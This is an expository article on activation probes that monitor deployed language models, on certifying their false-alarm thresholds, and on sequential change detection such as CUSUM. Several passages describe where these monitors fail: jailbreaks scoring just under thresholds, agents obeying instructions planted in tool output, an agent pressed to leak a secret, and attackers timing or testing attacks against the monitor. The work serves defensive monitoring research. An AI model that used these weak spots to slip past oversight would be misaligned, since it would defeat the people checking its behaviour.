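# Sequential detection of shifts in a deployed model's internal states

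## Activation monitors and the stream of scores they produce

An activation monitor is a safeguard for a deployed language model. While the model processes a request, the monitor computes a score from the model's internal state, and it raises an alarm when that score, or a long run of scores, meets some rule. Developers mostly use these monitors to catch single harmful exchanges. But the scores, kept in time order, also form a record of the whole service, and a statistician can test that record for a change-point, an unknown moment after which the scores come from a different distribution. Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. The test runs again as each score arrives, so every additional hour of monitoring adds another chance of a false alarm.

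Several large developers already compute such scores on live traffic. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a check on Claude's internal activations that takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Google has put similar checks into its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

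### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, typically thousands of numbers long. These vectors are the activations. At one layer, a 500-token response gives a table with 500 rows and thousands of columns. Most probes use the residual stream, the running sum to which each block of the network adds its output, according to *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which describes open-source software for running probes inside live services. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

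A probe is a small classifier that developers train on activations. The simplest kind is linear, and Kramár and colleagues trace it to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. It has a vector of weights w, one for each entry of the activation vector h, and a constant b. Its score is

s = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The term w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the products. Adding b gives z, which the sigmoid converts to a score between 0 and 1. In a toy model whose vectors have three entries, w might be (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b might be −3. A token with h = (2, −1, 0.5) then gives w·h = 1.1, so z = −1.9 and the score is 0.13. A token with h = (5, 1, −1) gives w·h = 4.7, so z = 1.7 and the score is 0.85. To train the monitor, the developer collects activations from examples with known labels and adjusts w and b until the harmful examples score high and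 the harmless ones low. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as h moves along it.

Scoring activations with a linear probe takes very little computation, because the model has to produce the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model from Google. A linear probe on all of its layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate language model of 4 billion parameters, which is small for a text classifier. This makes it practical for a developer to score every token of every request.

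It is safer to use a monitor's scores to rank cases than to read a score of 0.85 as an 85% probability of harm. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated. To choose which uncertain cases to send to a larger model, they picked those with scores closest to the median rather than to 0.5.

### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

To turn scores into decisions, the developer picks a threshold and flags every item that scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items flagged, and the detection rate is the share of harmful items flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

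A service can tolerate more false positives when a flag only triggers a second check than when it blocks the user. Cunningham and colleagues ran their two-stage system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which scored the traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Presumably nearly all the traffic was benign, so the probe's false-positive rate must have been close to 5.5%, which would be intolerable if each flag blocked a user.

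Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose that 94 of 100 benign items score below every harmful item and the other six score above every harmful item. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags only five benign items must be higher than every harmful item's score, so it misses all the harmful items.

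Real probes with a high AUROC can still miss many, and occasionally all, of the positive cases at a low false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but it caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases in their test data at a false-positive rate of 1%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms. Gao had required 40 positives before drawing conclusions and so labels the test as too small, but a monitor that was any good at that threshold would be unlikely to miss all 38 by chance.

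### Streams at several time scales

A linear probe gives one score per token, but most decisions concern a larger unit of text, such as a whole response. McKenzie and colleagues compared several ways to reduce a response to one score: the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, the highest rolling mean, and weighted averages. These methods can give very different scores for the same response. Suppose 12 consecutive tokens in a 400-token response score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The mean is 0.08, which looks harmless, but the maximum is 0.9 and the highest mean over any 16 consecutive tokens is 0.69.

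Taking the maximum score means one stray token can flag a whole response. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged w·h + b, the value before the sigmoid, over 16 tokens during training. In use, they replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new value with the previous average and so needs only one stored number per conversation.

Response scores can also be combined over time. If a service handles 1,000 requests an hour, the developer can average the 1,000 scores into one hourly figure or count how many crossed the threshold. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the hourly average has one of about 0.005. A shift of 0.02 would be hard to see in single scores, but it is about four standard deviations of the hourly average. This calculation assumes that requests are independent. When a user retries the same prompt 50 times or an automated agent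 works through a long task, the requests are correlated, and the hourly average varies more than the calculation predicts.

One probe on one service produces at least three streams of scores: one per token, one per response, and one per hour.

### Judging an item, locating a failure, detecting a shift

Developers put these streams to quite different uses, and it is easy to run them together because the probe is the same.

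One use of the scores is to decide whether a given item is harmful, which is the purpose of Anthropic's probe. For example, if someone asks for help with a chemical weapon and the exchange's score crosses the threshold, the exchange goes to the second classifier. The order in which requests arrive does not affect the decision on any of them.

Monitors can also be used to find where in a response a failure began. An agent may work for hours on a legitimate task and then turn to something it should not do, and a label on the finished session comes too late to stop it. Monitors locate the failure from the sequence of token scores. For example, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) score every token and flag the first one over the threshold.

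The remaining use is to detect a change in the distribution of the whole stream, which can happen even if no user has done anything alarming. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring at a service with hundreds of millions of users. That system compares distributions of structured descriptions of queries rather than activations, but a stream of probe scores poses the same problem. The evidence is spread over thousands of requests, and an alarm applies to a period of time rather than a single request.

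A threshold for single items cannot detect a shift in the scores. Suppose it flags 1.0% of requests in normal times and 1.3% after some change. Any one request is then 1.3 times as likely to be flagged after the change as before, and 0.997 times as likely not to be flagged, so either result is almost no evidence of whether the change has happened. A reviewer who opens the flagged requests may find each of them as innocuous as those from the week before. Moving the threshold does not help, because detecting the change still requires comparing the rates before and after it.

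Even an hour of traffic gives little evidence of a change. At 1,000 requests an hour, the expected number of flags rises from 10 to 13, while chance ordinarily moves the count up or down by about 3. Over a day, the expected number rises from 240 to 312 and chance accounts for about 15 either way, so the rise is clear. But a day is a long time to wait if the change is serious, and a larger change would have shown up much sooner. A fixed waiting period works poorly when nobody knows how large the change will be or when it will come.

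The shift may also leave the number of flags unchanged. For example, the average response score could rise gradually from 0.08 to 0.11 while every score stays below a threshold of 0.5.

### From factory inspection to language models

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the study of this problem to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, when Walter Shewhart proposed control limits. A factory measures its product at intervals and raises an alarm the first time a measurement falls outside the limits. The rule is easy to run, but it uses only the latest measurement, and Halme and Koivunen note that this can make it very slow to detect small changes. In the example above, an upper limit three standard deviations above the normal hourly count would be just over 19 flags. With the new average at 13, the count would exceed that limit in only about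 one hour in 25, and the rule would ignore the other 24 hours even though most of them would be a little high.

In 1954, E. S. Page proposed using moving averages or cumulative sums to retain evidence from past measurements. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is still the standard method. According to Halme and Koivunen, Shewhart and Page wanted methods that were easy to use and worked reasonably well in the factory, and the proofs that such rules are optimal came later.

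In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (June 2026), the statistician Yao Xie argued that deployed language models need a monitoring layer of sequential alarms, and that the question in deployment should move from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" In Xie's scheme, each completed interaction t produces a score Z_t. A statistic W_t summarises all the scores so far, and the alarm time is the first t at which W_t exceeds a limit b. The developer estimates how the scores behave in normal operation and sets b so that false alarms are rare. After an alarm, the developer might recalibrate, audit, call in human reviewers or suspend a feature.

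Xie also connects the two kinds of alarm. A developer who sets a single-item threshold for 1% false positives measures that rate on past traffic. After the distribution shifts, the rate may no longer hold, so a change alarm also warns that the developer may have to recalibrate the single-item threshold on new data.

The paper is a short position piece without experiments. Xie would build the monitoring on what an analyst can observe from outside (prompts, responses, feedback) and treat internal representations as an optional refinement, since they are specific to one model and outsiders often cannot access them. That seems right for an outside auditor, but a company that serves its own model already has the activations, and running a probe on them takes almost no extra compute. The dependence on one model is still a drawback for the company, because a new version of the model can change what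 an old probe's scores mean.

### What can move the stream

When the scores do shift, the cause may lie in several places:

- **The users.** New groups of customers arrive, existing ones take up new kinds of task, or attackers start a campaign.
- **The model.** *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), distillation into another model, further reinforcement learning, and changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation.
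- **Retrieved documents and tools.** The same question can bring back different text than it did a month ago.
- **A fault in serving.** The software that runs the model may hand the probe the wrong numbers.

An upgrade of the serving software could shift every score in the stream overnight, even if the users and the model stay the same. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, the layers of Llama-type models postpone their final addition to the residual stream and pass on two tensors instead of one. Khatri warns that code that copies only the first tensor gets the output of a single block instead of the residual stream. The copy still succeeds, and the probe still returns a number between 0 and 1.

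## What counts as one alarm, and how a threshold is certified

A developer who sets a monitor to flag 5% of benign items still has to decide what an item is. An agent may call the language model 20 times during one task, and the monitor scores every call. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the reviewer has to read about 5% of benign calls. If a flag stops the agent, a benign task is interrupted when the monitor flags any of its 20 calls, which is far more likely than a flag on one particular call. The unit of alarm is whatever a single alarm interrupts or sends for review, which may be a call, a response, a whole task or an hour of traffic.

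### From the rate per row to the rate per task

Test data for monitors usually come in rows, with one scored item in each. Suppose a benign task has n rows, and each row crosses the threshold with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of them crosses is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one alarm in the task is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 5%, this is 22.6% for five rows, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. If a service runs 1,000 benign tasks a day with ten calls each, a monitor that flags 5% of calls would stop about 400 of those tasks.

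The rows of one task usually have a lot in common, so independence is a poor assumption. Without it, the rate per task can be anywhere from p, the rate per row, to min(1, np), where n is the number of rows in the task. It equals p if the rows always cross together, and it reaches the upper limit if their crossings overlap as little as possible. With 5% per row and ten rows, the range is 5% to 50%. As Gao points out, testing on more rows doesn't narrow this range, because the rate per row doesn't determine the rate per task. To measure the rate per task, the developer has to count alarms per task.

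Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how often an activation probe raised at least one false alarm in an episode. One AI agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token, that the operator had told it to keep. The probe scored the second agent's activations before each call, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign calls. With the model Qwen3-32B, the episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If flags had been independent, about 69% of those episodes would have had at least one. The actual share was 59%, because flags clustered in the same episodes. A rule that halted the agent at any flag would still have stopped most of the episodes in which it kept the secret.

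A developer could keep the rate per task below a target α by cutting the rate per row to α/n. With ten rows and a target of 5%, that means 0.5% per row, and the upper bound np guarantees the result however the rows depend on each other. But this is too strict where flags cluster, and n differs from task to task. A simpler method is to give each task a single score, the highest among its rows. A task raises at least one alarm exactly when this score crosses the threshold, so the developer can set the threshold on these maxima without modeling the dependence between rows. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts alarms this way within a single output, flagging the whole sequence if any step crosses the threshold.

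Counting false alarms by episode instead of by call can greatly reduce detection. With Raghav's per-call threshold, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%. When Raghav raised the threshold until only about one well-behaved episode in twenty contained a flag, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes by the time of the leak. This second result is slightly optimistic because Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes.

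### A threshold with a guarantee

If a threshold is set at the value that 5% of a sample of benign units exceed, its true false-positive rate will often be above 5%. This happens because the threshold depends on the sample's highest scores, which are partly due to chance. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and chose, for each, the lowest threshold that at most 5% of its benign points exceeded. In about half of the datasets, the true false-positive rate was above 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

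Tong and colleagues' remedy is to raise the threshold just enough to make a bad outcome unlikely. In Gao's version for a monitor with many rows per unit, the developer starts with m benign units that were not used to train the probe.

1. For each unit, take the highest score among its rows.
2. Sort the m maxima from highest to lowest, and call the r-th of them T_r.
3. Raise an alarm on a new unit if its highest score is strictly above T_r.

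The developer still has to choose r. Let q be the true rate at which benign units exceed T_r. The developer can't observe q, which depends on which units were sampled, but can work out its distribution without knowing the distribution of the scores. Each maximum in the sample is exceeded by some share of all benign units. A randomly drawn unit is as likely to be in the top 1% as in any other 1%, so these shares behave like random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The highest maximum has the smallest share, so q is the r-th smallest of the m shares and follows the Beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1, whose mean is r/(m + 1). *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proves that the same distribution holds for thresholds in tests of whether a model has memorised a text.

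The rate q exceeds the target α only if fewer than r of the m units belong to the top α of the population. Each unit belongs to it with probability α, so

P(q > α) = Σ C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^(m − j), summed over j = 0, …, r − 1,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from m. The developer picks the largest r for which this probability is at most δ, the accepted risk of a bad threshold. With δ = 5%, the threshold is certified at 95% confidence.

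With 100 benign units and a target of 5%, setting the threshold at the highest of the 100 maxima leaves a 0.6% probability that the true rate is above 5%. The probability is 3.7% for the second-highest and 11.8% for the third, so the rule selects the second-highest. The obvious method, which lets five of the 100 units exceed the threshold, would set it at the sixth-highest and leave a 62% probability that the true rate is above 5%. The certified threshold has an average true rate of only 2/101, or about 2%, so the monitor misses some harmful units that a threshold at exactly 5% would have caught. This loss shrinks as the sample grows. With 372 units, the rule selects the 12th-highest, for an average rate of 3.2%.

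### How many benign units it takes

With too few units, even the highest score in the sample is not high enough. For r = 1 the formula reduces to (1 − α)^m, and setting this to at most δ gives

m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α).

For a 5% target at 95% confidence, the ratio is 58.4, so the developer needs 59 benign units. A 10% target requires 29 units, a 1% target 299 and a 0.1% target 2,995. With fewer units than the target requires, the method cannot certify a finite threshold, and the monitor should not raise alarms.

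In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, Deng (2026) used the same arithmetic to set alarms for photographs of factory products. With 150 defect-free images, the lowest false-alarm rate Deng could certify was 1.98%. For a 10% target, the rule set the threshold at the ninth-highest score, which implies an average rate of 6.0%. The mean rates on new images were between 4.8% and 6.8%. On a second dataset, one of the six runs exceeded the target, at 12.3%, as can occasionally happen with a certificate at 95% confidence.

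A developer can calibrate with fewer units by accepting a weaker guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish control with high probability, as above, from control on average over the possible calibration samples. Average control only requires r/(m + 1) ≤ α, so 19 benign units are enough for a 5% target. With 100 units, average control sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, while high-probability control sets it at the second-highest. But a given service calibrates only once, and with the fifth-highest score the true rate is above 5% for 44% of calibration samples. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on mathematical reasoning, average control caught more of the wrong solutions, as expected from its lower threshold. Average control seems fine when an alarm only triggers a quick second check, but high-probability control is worth the extra units when an alarm halts an agent.

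Either guarantee requires calibration units that are independent and come from the same distribution as future benign units. Tong and colleagues and Deng both state these requirements. The number m counts independent units, so 59 chunks of text from three conversations count as far fewer than 59. The units must also be new to the probe, which has usually learned to give low scores to the benign examples it was trained on. When Raghav set a per-episode threshold on the training episodes, it flagged 29% of well-behaved test episodes instead of about 5%.

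If many units share the same score, the guarantee still holds as long as the monitor raises no alarm on scores equal to the threshold, but the true rate is then lower than it needs to be. *E-valuator* (2025) takes the same approach to agents. It records the highest value of a running measure of evidence in each past trajectory and sets the alarm threshold from the sorted maxima.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

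A certificate limits false alarms but doesn't show how much harm the monitor will catch. Gao measured both on four prediction tasks. For each task, Gao fixed the probe, calculated thresholds for false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence, and applied them to separate test data. The table gives the results for the main activation monitor in each setting.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Benign units for calibration | AUROC | False alarms at the 5% / 10% target | Detected at the 5% / 10% target |
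|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | Whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 2.0% | 50.0% / 64.6% |
| Refusals | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 8.7% | 71.9% / 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 18.7% | 5.3% / 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

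Gao had set a bar of 80% detection at both targets, and no monitor reached it. Activations were still useful. On the high-stakes prompts, a monitor that saw only the text caught 37.8% of positive cases at the 5% target, and a monitor that combined text and activations caught 64.2%. (Gao also argues that activations can't contain more information than the text they come from, so a gain like this means that the probe finds the information more easily.)

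The browser-agent monitor failed because there were too few benign units. Gao counted each task template as one unit, since runs of the same template are not independent, and only 23 benign templates were available. The minimum is 29 for a 10% target and 59 for a 5% target, so the monitor abstained. It therefore produced no false alarms, but Gao rightly doesn't count this as a success. An AUROC of 0.874 suggests that the scores are informative, and more benign templates might have made them usable.

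The refusal monitor had enough units, but it separated the two classes poorly among the highest benign scores, where a threshold has to sit to keep the false-positive rate within 5%. More than a quarter of the refusals scored below that threshold. The strictness of the certificate explains little of this, since an uncertified threshold aimed at 5% caught 74.8% of refusals and the certified one caught 71.9%. More calibration data can't fix poor separation, which takes a better probe or one trained for low false-positive rates. Gao retrained the refusal probe to rank well at false-positive rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% target rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This is only a hint that choosing probes by AUROC can select the wrong one, because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar attempt at 5% made detection worse.

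Separation in the tail can be much worse. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Against one family of attacks on Llama-2, a detector had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught 11.4% of attacks at the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. Most of the attacks scored just below that threshold, so detection rose to 100% when the actual false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

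On AgentDojo, Gao's calibration did not carry over to new data. Gao counted alarms by case, where a case was one user task combined with one planted instruction, attempted ten times by the agent with different random seeds. A case counted as a false alarm if the highest score among its safe attempts crossed the threshold, and as a detection if the highest score among its unsafe attempts did. Cases with both kinds of attempt counted towards both rates. For the 10% target, the rule set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 benign maxima, which should give about four false alarms in 75 test cases. The main activation monitor, which reads the last token of the agent's prompt, gave 14, or 18.7%. If calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17%.

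The combined and text-only monitors did no better, with 15 false alarms (20.0%) each, so the problem probably came from the cases rather than the activations. Gao used different user tasks for calibration and testing, and the test tasks may have produced higher scores. The certificate may also have been too optimistic from the start, because AgentDojo pairs each user task with several planted instructions. Cases that share a user task are probably correlated, so 100 of them provide less evidence than 100 independent cases.

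The AgentDojo monitor mentioned earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught no positive cases at the 5% target, was a different one that averages activations over the whole prompt. At the 10% target it caught four of the 38 positive cases, and it gave no false alarms at either target. Gao computed its AUROC over single attempts, while the thresholds applied to the maximum over each whole case.

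Using ten attempts per case had a large effect on the results. When Gao recalculated them with one attempt per case, the text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% target, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts. Only four of the ten possible single-attempt versions had enough benign cases for a 5% threshold. A service that runs each task once can't reuse the ten-attempt threshold or its error rates.

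Gao's audit is good evidence that these failures occur, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the four settings are not a random sample. Gao fixed the analysis in advance for AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench, but each test covered only one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. Gao had already seen earlier results for the other two settings. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training data, although detection on the unseen requests was about the same. The certificates are also averages over all benign units. In AgentDojo at the 5% target, the text-only monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack.

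### A cyber-misuse probe calibrated on whole traces

Alfano and colleagues, whose token-by-token monitor was described earlier, got a much better result at the same nominal rate. Their probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters. It takes the activations of Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI, as input and carries a summary of the conversation from one token to the next. They trained it on about a million labelled chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. The chunks came from 52,387 whole conversations, called traces, most of them long sessions with agents.

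Alfano and colleagues set thresholds by counting false alarms per trace, because one false flag can interrupt a whole session. They chose separate thresholds for users' requests and for the model's assistance, since benign scores differ between the two. Then they moved both by the same amount until at most 5% of 3,846 benign validation traces contained a flag. On new test data, the probe flagged 5.44% of benign traces and caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. A text monitor using the large language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% at its own 5% setting.

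The false alarm rate in these figures depends heavily on the unit. The probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in benign traces, but 5.44% of the traces. Traces in the test set have about 19 scored chunks on average. If benign traces are about that long, independent flags would have hit roughly 14% of them, so flags must have clustered here too. A threshold that flagged 5% of the chunks in benign traces would have interrupted a much larger share of benign sessions.

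They did not use a certified threshold, but certification would make little difference with this many traces. The obvious method lets 192 of the 3,846 benign traces exceed the threshold, and certification at 95% confidence would allow about 170 if the traces were independent. Many of them belong to groups of related conversations, so the number allowed should be somewhat lower.

These results are consistent with Gao's because the setups differed. The cyber-misuse probe mostly has to recognise harmful content in text that the model is reading or writing. In AgentDojo, the monitor had to predict, just after the agent read the planted instruction, whether the agent would obey it. Gao also fitted the monitor on only 345 cases, compared with a million labelled chunks for the probe. A threshold at the second-highest of 100 benign maxima depends on one or two odd cases, while a threshold near the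 192nd-highest of 3,846 barely moves if a few traces change. Alfano and colleagues also drew their validation and test traces from the same mix of sources, so their calibration was unlikely to fail.

Their probe also catches less as the target tightens. At a 1% target per trace, it caught 65.0% of harmful chunks, though it still flagged at least one chunk in 80.2% of harmful traces. For a service with millions of benign sessions a day, even 1% would be too many to interrupt, so the probe would have to feed a second check.

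In a replay of recorded attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards, the probe reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56% at the 5% setting. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, and someone who could test attacks against it would probably succeed more often.

The labels are another weak point, because they come from a language model that applied the company's cyber policy. In harmful traces, the probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled benign. Alfano and colleagues inspected these chunks by hand and found that many appeared to be harmful. That would mean the probe's true error rate is lower than the measured one, though nobody knows it precisely.

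The 5.44% is an average over sources with very different false-alarm rates. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 2.5% of benign traces from the company's synthetic data, 6.9% of those from deployment and 19.3% of those from Gray Swan, a security firm that supplies adversarial test data. The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from a separate dataset, the rate was 0.56%. A developer whose users mostly write ordinary code could lower the threshold and catch more misuse, while one who serves security researchers might need to raise it to keep false alarms at 5%.

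## Detecting a change in a stream: false alarms, delay and the cumulative sum

A change alarm monitors one stream for as long as the service runs, so a false-positive rate per item doesn't suit it. Given enough time, almost every useful rule will raise a false alarm. The developer can choose how often that happens, but making false alarms rarer also delays the detection of real changes.

### How often a rule raises false alarms

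Suppose a stream has one observation per window, such as an hourly average of probe scores, measured in standard deviations from its normal mean. The observations X_1, X_2, … come from a probability density f0 before an unknown time ν, the change-point, and from another density f1 from ν onward. A detection rule is a stopping time T, the number of the observation at which the alarm goes off. The decision to stop at observation n can use only X_1 to X_n.

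The average run length (ARL) is the expected value of T when no change ever happens, written E_∞[T]. If the developer restarts the rule after each false alarm, an ARL of 1,000 hourly windows means a false alarm about every six weeks.

An ARL of 1,000 doesn't promise 1,000 quiet windows. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey whose co-authors include Yao Xie, note that the waiting time to a false alarm is close to exponential for the usual rules. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first m windows is therefore about

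1 − exp(−m/ARL).

With an average run length (ARL) of 1,000 windows before a false alarm, the chance of a false alarm is 9.5% in the first 100 windows and 63% in the first 1,000. A developer who wants no more than a 1% chance in the first 100 windows needs an ARL of about 10,000.

The formula depends on the exponential shape, which the ARL alone doesn't guarantee. For example, a rule that alarms at the first window with probability one half, and otherwise at window 1,999, also has an ARL of 1,000. According to Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, the ARL is an adequate measure for the popular rules when the observations are independent, but not necessarily when they are dependent. As an alternative, they discuss capping the chance of a false alarm within any stretch of m windows, given that none has occurred before that stretch, which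 is generally stricter than requiring a minimum ARL.

A developer might prefer to limit the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm. Any rule with a finite ARL will eventually raise one with probability 1. To keep the probability at 5% over an unlimited future, a rule must require more and more evidence as time passes, so later changes take longer to detect.

### Three ways to measure delay

The average delay after a change depends on when the change comes and on how close the rule already was to an alarm. Gary Lorden's criterion of 1971 takes the worst case over both. For each possible change-point, it assumes the least favourable history before the change:

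sup over ν and over histories of E_ν[(T − ν + 1)^+ | X_1, …, X_(ν−1)].

Here E_ν is the expectation when the change comes at ν, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder version in 1985. It still takes the worst change-point but averages over all histories that have not yet led to an alarm:

sup over ν of E_ν[T − ν | T ≥ ν].

Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures*, recommend Lorden's criterion when the cause of the change reacts to the observations, and Pollak's when the cause is independent of them. The argument comes from *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008), which derives the two criteria from different assumptions about how the change time arises. On a deployed service, an attacker who could infer the monitor's state might wait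 until it was far from an alarm, while a faulty software update would arrive regardless of that state. The two criteria give the same value for the cumulative sum, because both worst cases occur when the change is present from the first observation.

Albert Shiryaev's criterion, from the early 1960s, treats the change-point ν as random with a known distribution. The aim is to minimise the average delay while keeping P(T < ν), the probability that the alarm comes before the change, at or below a limit α. This probability also helps to interpret an ARL. If changes come at random about once in 1,000 windows and the ARL is 1,000, false alarms are as frequent as changes, so the false alarm comes first in about half of all cases. Cutting that to 5% requires an ARL of about 19,000.

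Other criteria suit particular applications. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) maximises the probability of an alarm within a fixed number of observations after the change, which makes sense if a later alarm would be useless. Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, penalise a false alarm according to how long before the change it comes. In their example, a car engine makes odd noises before it fails, and the driver would welcome an alarm shortly before the failure, although the standard criteria count it as false.

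### Building the cumulative sum

To build the rule, start with the log-likelihood ratio of an observation,

ℓ(x) = ln(f1(x)/f0(x)).

It is positive if x is more probable after the change than before it, and negative if x is less probable. After the change, its average is D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f1 from f0:

D = ∫ f1(x) ln(f1(x)/f0(x)) dx.

Before the change, its average is negative. A running total of the log-likelihood ratios therefore tends to fall until the change-point and rise afterwards.

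The trouble with a plain total is that a long quiet period drives it far below zero, and it would have to climb all the way back before an alarm. Page's CUSUM measures the rise from the lowest point so far. This is the same as resetting the total whenever it would go negative:

W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + ℓ(X_n)), with W_0 = 0.

The rule raises an alarm when W_n reaches a threshold b. It needs to store only one number.

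Suppose the observations are normal with standard deviation 1, and the change raises their mean from 0 to 0.5. Then ℓ(x) = 0.5x − 0.125. In the following made-up trace, the mean rises at observation 5.

| n | X_n | ℓ(X_n) | W_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −0.675 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.325 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 6 | −0.3 | −0.275 | 0.200 |
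| 7 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.525 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.700 |

None of the last four observations is unusual by itself, but W rises over the four. It drops from 0.475 to 0.200 at observation 6, which was below the old mean, but stays above zero, so part of the earlier evidence still counts. W_n is the log-likelihood ratio for the most plausible start of a change, so the last reset can be used to estimate when the change began. Here W was last zero at observation 4, so the estimated start is observation 5.

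### Why a threshold of ln(γ) guarantees the run length

If a developer wants an ARL of at least γ, setting b = ln(γ) is always enough, provided that f0 is right and the observations are independent. The easiest proof uses a close relative of CUSUM, the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic. Write Λ_n = f1(X_n)/f0(X_n) for the likelihood ratio without the logarithm. The statistic is

R_n = (1 + R_(n−1)) Λ_n, with R_0 = 0.

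R_n expands into a sum with one term for each possible start of the change. The term for a change at observation k is the product of the likelihood ratios from k to n. The corresponding rule raises an alarm when R_n reaches a threshold A.

Without a change, Λ_n averages 1, because ∫ f0 · (f1/f0) = ∫ f1 = 1. Given the past, R_n therefore averages 1 + R_(n−1), so R_n − n has no drift. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky use this fact to bound the ARL. Because R_n − n has no drift, it still averages zero at the alarm time, so the ARL equals the average value of R at the alarm. The alarm is raised only when R is at least A, so the ARL is at least A.

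CUSUM with threshold ln(γ) also has an ARL of at least γ. Whenever W_n is positive, exp(W_n) is the largest term in the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic R_n, so W_n can't reach ln(γ) before R_n reaches γ.

### Why detection takes about ln(γ)/D observations

After a change, each observation adds D to the running total on average, so CUSUM needs roughly b/D observations to climb from zero to its threshold b, or ln(γ)/D when b = ln(γ). Lorden and later Tze Leung Lai proved that the smallest possible worst-case delay for any rule with an ARL of at least γ is ln(γ)/D times a factor that tends to 1 as γ grows, so no such rule can do much better than CUSUM when γ is large.

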